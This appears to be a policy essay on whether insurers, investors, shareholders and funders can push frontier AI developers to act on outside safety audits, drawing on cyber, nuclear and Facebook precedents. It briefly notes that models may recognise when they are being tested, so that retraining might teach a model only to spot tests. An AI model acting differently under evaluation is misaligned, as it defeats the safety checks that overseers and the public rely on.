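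An audit is even less help with losses that hit many customers at the same time. Insurers can pay the customers who claim in a given year because most customers don't. If thousands of businesses use the same model and it fails, they may all claim at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price a model provider's mistake that spreads to many. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such combined losses. Even a model that passed a thorough audit could have a rare fault that affects everyone using it, so insurers may limit or exclude the risk whatever the auditor finds.

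The largest developers can also insure themselves through a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Many big companies own one. OpenAI has discussed setting one up, according to PYMNTS. A captive could formally require an audit, but its managers would be enforcing that requirement against their own employer.

Competition may then loosen any remaining conditions. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect brokers and clients to press for light checks, as they have in cyber insurance. They also warn that an insurer can save money by reducing a customer's legal liability instead of the danger. In cyber cases, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes stop investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff might obtain the record. Lawyers might similarly advise an AI company against inviting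 evaluators.

In a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI, an AIUC employee points out that insurers profit from reducing risk. Once an insurer has sold a policy, every claim it prevents saves it money, and safer customers let it offer cheaper policies and win business. This is true, but having a reason to reduce risk doesn't mean an insurer knows how to make a frontier model safer.

Trout, who works at AIUC and favours regulation by insurance, does not expect it to achieve its full potential for frontier AI without government intervention. His view is a stronger objection to Brundage's prediction than it would be from a critic of regulation by insurance. By December 2026, some insurers were testing the agents that businesses use, and the Wall Street Journal described simulation tests as a "de facto audit". No insurer appears to have announced that it made a frontier developer undergo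 the kind of audit Brundage proposes.

### What happened with cyber insurance

American officials once had similar hopes for cyber insurance. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market, expecting insurers to find out which protections worked and give discounts to companies that used them.

The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little for security. Most insurers send applicants a long questionnaire but set the premium mainly by revenue and industry. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and still have old accounts without it. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff draw on the history of the market, so they do not measure how secure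 the same companies would have been without insurance.

Studies of insurers' practices have had mixed results. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues analysed the policies, questionnaires and pricing formulas that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some formulas charged a flat rate and others used revenue and industry, but the more sophisticated ones also adjusted the premium for particular security controls, so some insurers rewarded better security, at least in their filed formulas. Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham examined insurers' use of big data and AI in 2021, and Trout quotes their conclusion that the effect on insurers' behaviour seemed minimal and "largely symbolic".

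The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, has published conflicting views on whether cyber insurance improves security. In June 2025, it reported that underwriting was beginning to bring measurable improvements, and that security chiefs used insurers' questions to persuade their boards to pay for stronger protection (FDD, 2025). In May 2026, it told the US Treasury that cyber insurance was not improving security behaviour (FDD, 2026). Both could be partly right if insurers' questions occasionally help a security chief persuade a board but change little across the economy.

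Trout argues in defence that insurers can require a control even when they can't price it, as many have done with multi-factor authentication. Trout also shows that cyber insurers have generally set their overall prices well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, but insurers paid out only 32.4% of their cyber premiums in claims that year, which shows that they can make money from a risk without reducing it. Trout concedes that good overall pricing is little evidence of how accurately insurers price each customer.

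Better evidence that insurance can prevent accidents comes from outside computing. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, whose work Trout cites, studied underground fuel tanks in American states over 14 years. One state closed a public fund that paid to clean up leaks, so tank owners had to buy private insurance priced by risk. The change reduced the number of leaks by more than 20%. The researchers could compare the same kind of tank under two systems, but nobody has managed a similar comparison for cyber insurance.

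Insurers could price tanks by risk because they could see each tank's age and construction and had records of thousands of leaks. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes a similar case in commercial property, where owners facing higher premiums installed new roofs and negotiated better rates. An insurer can inspect a roof, but it would find it much harder to check whether retraining had made a model honest or had only taught it to recognise tests.

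### Peer review and insurance in nuclear power

American nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent, because insurers closely examine how each plant operates. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers plants' liability to the public, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects the plants. After each inspection it calculates an "Engineering Rating Factor", which changes the premium.

Plant operators also own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves. If one operator's carelessness causes an accident, the others help pay for it, so each has a reason to want the others inspected.

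After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to review and rate each site. The ratings are confidential, but the insurer Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) has taken them into account when setting its terms. A poor review can therefore cost an operator money without the public learning of the weakness. An AI insurer could likewise read a full audit report that would be dangerous to publish.

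It is difficult to tell how much the insurance contributed to safety. American plants improved after 1979, but in the same period the government tightened its rules and operators learned from the accident. No study appears to separate the effect of NEIL's terms from the effects of these other changes. Trout says the nuclear insurers fit the theory that specialised insurers work harder to prevent losses, but does not measure how many accidents they prevented.

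One well-known case suggests that peer review needed a regulator's backing. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years and had identified much of the problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Senior executives left only after the shutdown, when INPO told the owner's board that its management was to blame.

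Nuclear operators also cannot avoid their insurers as easily as AI developers can. The law requires them to have insurance, and American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on some of it, so an operator that dislikes an inspection cannot switch to a rival for that cover. The government had to create these conditions because no insurer would cover a nuclear plant in the industry's early years.

Trout proposes a similar law for the few companies that train the most capable models. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes and could not buy it from a captive (an insurer owned by the company it insures). Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout, but that most would refuse to go much beyond $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers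 to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers did not.

A mutual insurer would give OpenAI and Anthropic a financial reason to care whether the other had repaired its faults. It would also need engineers who understood both companies' models, and Trout suggests that developers could lend them. Nuclear operators have lent staff in this way, but most of them sold electricity in different regions and had few valuable secrets. AI developers would be showing their safeguards to employees of their closest competitors.

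## Investors, grant-makers and other sources of money

OpenAI has at most about $300 million of insurance against emerging AI risks, according to press reports, while Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November 2026. Developers therefore depend far more on investors than on insurers, and investors could refuse to invest until a developer repairs a fault. Grant-makers now have little money in the developers, but they fund many of the evaluators, so they influence which faults people look for.

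### Conditions and board seats

Investors have the most power before they pay. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank led a funding round for OpenAI worth up to $40 billion, on the condition that it would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. An investor could set a similar condition about safety, but no frontier developer appears to have disclosed one.

A board seat lets a funder keep influencing a developer after the money has been paid. A director can ask for unredacted test results and vote to delay a release. In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money itself. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no commercial models, so a director would have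 found little to fix, and nobody has reported that Karnofsky used his seat to request test results or delay a release. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, more than 30 times the grant, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must publish a prospectus that describes its business and risks. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It is 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

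Several of the warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing concern safety tests. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes the company's statement that models' possible awareness of its tests is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". METR had called this a significant issue a year earlier. Anthropic also warned that it might discover some abilities only after releasing a model and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

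In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that Anthropic will bring in embedded outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Published accounts of the filing mention no promise to follow the evaluators' recommendations. Anthropic also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were uncertain, and did not give the amount.

These warnings have legal consequences that a system card may not have. The State of AI, a news site, describes risk factors as a legal representation of what managers believe could go wrong. Under US law, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus was materially misleading, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover up to the difference between the offer price and a later, lower price, minus any part of the fall that had other causes. Anthropic sold about 980 million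 shares at $83. If a misleading statement about safety cut the price to $60, the buyers' losses would be about $22.5 billion.

A case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, suggests that this kind of liability can cost a company money for not disclosing a flaw, even one it fixed promptly. In 2018 Google's engineers found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. They fixed it, but Google did not tell the public, and Alphabet's reports to investors still described such problems as something that might happen. Shareholders sued under a related rule that does require proof of intent or recklessness, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

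A developer can therefore reduce this liability by disclosing a weakness. Anthropic has warned investors that its models may recognise when they are being tested, so a shareholder would now find it harder to sue over that problem, whether or not Anthropic improves the tests.

Anthropic's shareholders also have little say in how it is run. The table combines details from thezvi and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

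| Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|
| The seven co-founders, through one shared holding | 50.1% on ordinary matters |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
| Public shareholders | A minority on ordinary matters |
| Google and Amazon | Hold shares without ordinary votes |
| Employees, mostly in proportion to shares pledged to charity | Special matters only |

According to thezvi, Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust. An investor who wanted Anthropic to act on a METR finding would have to persuade the founders or sell their stake.

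### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders of the big technology companies can put resolutions to a vote at the annual meeting. Most are advisory, so a board may ignore even those that win a majority. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that support for shareholder proposals in general was 27.9% in 2026.

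| Company | What the proposal asked for | Year | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 2026 | 12.2% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 2026 | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | Formal responsibility for AI oversight for the board's audit committee | 2026 | 3.7% |
| Meta | Report on the risks of how it obtains and uses AI data | 2026 | 10.2% |
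| Amazon | Report on how AI and data centres affect its emissions targets | 2026 | 18.4% |
| Microsoft | Report on whether it can detect misuse of its AI and cloud services in human rights abuses | 2025 | Over 26% |

Founders control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how Alphabet's other shareholders voted by assuming that all 8.36 billion votes attached to its ten-vote shares were cast against each proposal. The training-data proposal received 1.51 billion of about 12.37 billion votes. Under that assumption, the other shareholders cast about 4.01 billion votes, and nearly 38% of those were in favour. By the same method, the audit committee proposal won only 11.5% of the other shareholders' votes.

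Founders' control explains only some of the weak support for shareholder proposals. It can't explain the fall in support since 2024, because the founders had the same control then. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. An evaluator's finding might provide the clear problem, but none of the ten proposals at Alphabet in 2026 asked the company to act on such a finding.

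Large investors can add credibility to a proposal without owning much of the company. More than 40 investors backed a proposal at Alphabet for a report on gaps in its data governance, including how governments use its cloud and AI services. They managed $1.15 trillion, but their $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares made up only about 0.05% of the company, based on figures in Nolan (2026), *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*. Norway's sovereign wealth fund also supported the proposal, which won 6% of the vote.

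The clearest sign of a response to investors is that Alphabet created a board committee for risk and compliance in October 2025 and later cited it as a reason to reject the audit committee proposal. The committee met once that year. Alphabet may have created it partly to prevent such demands, but the vote on the proposal can't have been the cause because it came eight months later.

Microsoft's shareholders will vote on their proposal again on 8 December 2026, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Other companies' shareholders may find it harder to get a vote. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, stopped reviewing companies' requests to exclude proposals for the 2026 season. Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. A year earlier, it tried to exclude 12, and four reached the ballot.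 The commission is now moving to end federal oversight of such votes, though Microsoft has promised to preserve its shareholders' rights through 2027, according to Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026).

In a proposal for Amazon's next shareholder meeting, SOC Investment Group (2026) has asked the company to report what it earns on its AI data centres, its own models and its stakes in AI laboratories. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so its shareholders could have asked what it does when an evaluator criticises Anthropic, but this proposal is about financial returns.

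### The safety conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI needed permission from two state officials before it could give investors ordinary shares. It began as a nonprofit, and attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose the new structure, on terms that included the following:

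- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require mitigations or stop a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and receives everything its directors get.
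- California's attorney general can meet senior managers every quarter and must have 21 days' notice of a change of control or mission.

The second term could help outside evaluators a great deal, because the committee could order a repair when they found a worrying flaw that did not cross a threshold. But the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed does not mention outside evaluators, so the committee need not hear from them or answer them. The attorney general may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major changes such as a sale. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

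Critics disagree about how much this achieved. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, called the rule for directors a critical foundation. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen considers the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it has never visibly imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). There appears to be no public case of the committee stopping a release. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it attributed the decision to tests by its own staff.

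Even so, this is the best example of financial pressure strengthening a safety demand on a frontier developer. The attorneys general had the legal authority, and SoftBank's deadline made delay expensive for OpenAI. The attorneys general obtained a change in who makes safety decisions, but did not ask OpenAI to fix any particular fault.

### Facebook's civil rights audit

Facebook, now Meta, faced pressure from advertisers and shareholders while auditors examined it. It announced a civil rights audit in May 2018, after campaign groups and members of Congress complained about discriminatory advertising, voter suppression and hate speech. It hired Laura Murphy, a former director of the American Civil Liberties Union's Washington office, who worked with lawyers from a civil rights firm. They reported in 2018, 2019 and July 2020.

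The auditors' recommendations included a senior executive responsible for civil rights, stronger rules against voter suppression, and more work on bias in algorithms. In the final report they credited Facebook with some progress but called several of its decisions serious setbacks, including leaving up posts by President Trump about postal voting.

In November 2021 the company published its own count of what had happened to 117 recommendations and commitments.

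| Status, according to Meta | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 65 | 56% |
| In progress | 42 | 36% |
| Still under evaluation | 6 | 5% |
| Declined | 4 | 3% |

Murphy's team checked Facebook's earlier promises in the second and third reports, but nobody outside the company appears to have verified the 2021 count. That count came from the civil rights team under Roy Austin, whom Facebook had hired to fill the post that the auditors recommended. Outsiders can easily confirm that appointment, but they would struggle to check a claim that engineers now review algorithms for bias. For housing ads, however, a court settlement later set numerical targets for Meta and gave it an outside reviewer.

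The advertisers also seem to deserve little credit for this. More than 1,000 companies joined a boycott called Stop Hate for Profit in July 2020, two years after the audit began. Just before the boycott, Facebook did agree to an outside audit of its controls for advertisers. But Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told staff that the advertisers would soon return and that Facebook would not change its policies over a small part of its revenue. Revenue in the next quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. Facebook had millions of small advertisers, so the boycott threatened too little of its income to have much influence.

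Shareholders had even less leverage. In 2020 they proposed adding a civil rights expert to the board, but Zuckerberg held most of the votes and the proposal failed. Campaigners, lawmakers and the embarrassment of a critical public report probably did more to secure the changes. A frontier developer with a few very large customers might be easier to influence. According to The New Republic, two business customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

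### Why investors have not enforced a finding

No investor or grant-maker is publicly known to have made a frontier developer act on an audit finding. Private agreements may require developers to do so, but such terms are probably rare.

Developers can choose among investors. After METR published two critical reviews that autumn, Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at a price above its range. An investor that insisted on Anthropic fixing the problems could have lost its place to one that did not. itbb notes in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that the group SaferAI cut its score for Anthropic's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, while the company's valuation rose sharply. Fast-growing revenue can explain the valuation, but the lower scores evidently did not deter investors.

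Investors also profit when developers release models quickly. Anthropic told its investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Google and Amazon, its biggest backers, have another reason to want it to grow, because they also sell it cloud services. According to thezvi, Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's services and $110 billion on Amazon's. A fix that delays a model could cost both companies money as shareholders and as suppliers.

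Investors tolerate some delay. In a reply reproduced by thezvi, Amodei writes that Anthropic held back general release of its Mythos-class models from February to June 2026 until it had stronger cyber safeguards, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Managers made that choice, and no investor is known to have demanded or blocked it.

Investors can influence an AI developer even without votes on its board. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft and other investors had no votes on that board, but they pressed for his return, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the board reinstated him within five days. SoftBank made half of a $40 billion funding round conditional on OpenAI adopting the corporate structure it wanted. Investors have pressed OpenAI when they cared enough about the outcome, so the main obstacle to their pressing for fixes to problems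 found in safety audits is probably that they expect to earn more without those fixes.

### Who pays the evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and some took money from developers they helped to evaluate. A small group of charities, companies and governments provided most of the funding, which was more concentrated than chance would produce. The study could cover only what evaluators and funders disclose.

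Funders influence findings mainly by choosing what to pay for. Open Philanthropy invited proposals to improve tests of AI capabilities and was more selective about those from businesses. Its grants were typically $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. There are few large funders, so a test that interests none of them may never happen. Evaluators may also be reluctant to criticise a funder's favourite theory of AI risk, though a donor has less reason than a developer to want favourable findings about a model.

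Money from a developer can create a more direct problem. In late 2024 the research group Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI now commits to disclosing sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares.

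An evaluator that depends on a few donors can have an unstable income. itbb's *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. Charities often record a multi-year grant in full in the year it is promised, so the fall may look worse than it was, but Redwood was still drawing on its reserves.

METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, earlier described a looser rule that allowed gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, if these made up less than half of METR's funding. METR still accepts free use of the companies' models, which a developer could withdraw. Its supporters include donors who give on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn,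 led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, a tie that METR's policy does not cover.

METR had revenue of $13.6 million in 2025 and an operating budget of $8.2 million, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*. That budget is about 2% of what Anthropic and its paid evaluator, Accenture, together plan to invest each year. METR was still appealing for donations in 2026, but no total for that year appears to be public. METR's *Why donate?* presents independent funding as one way it keeps its research accurate. Barnes has said that fundraising limits hiring because AI companies pay so much.

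METR may soon miss out on more donations because of the ban on employees' gifts. Anthropic's listing has made many of its staff rich, and some have pledged shares to charity. They are among the people most likely to want to fund safety evaluations, but METR can't take their money while they work at Anthropic.

A small part of METR's income comes from the European AI Office, which pays it for technical help in assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The office is part of the European Commission, which, unlike METR's donors, can order a developer to reduce a serious risk. But the office is paying for advice on methods, and METR has not said that the contract requires the office to act on what METR finds inside a company.
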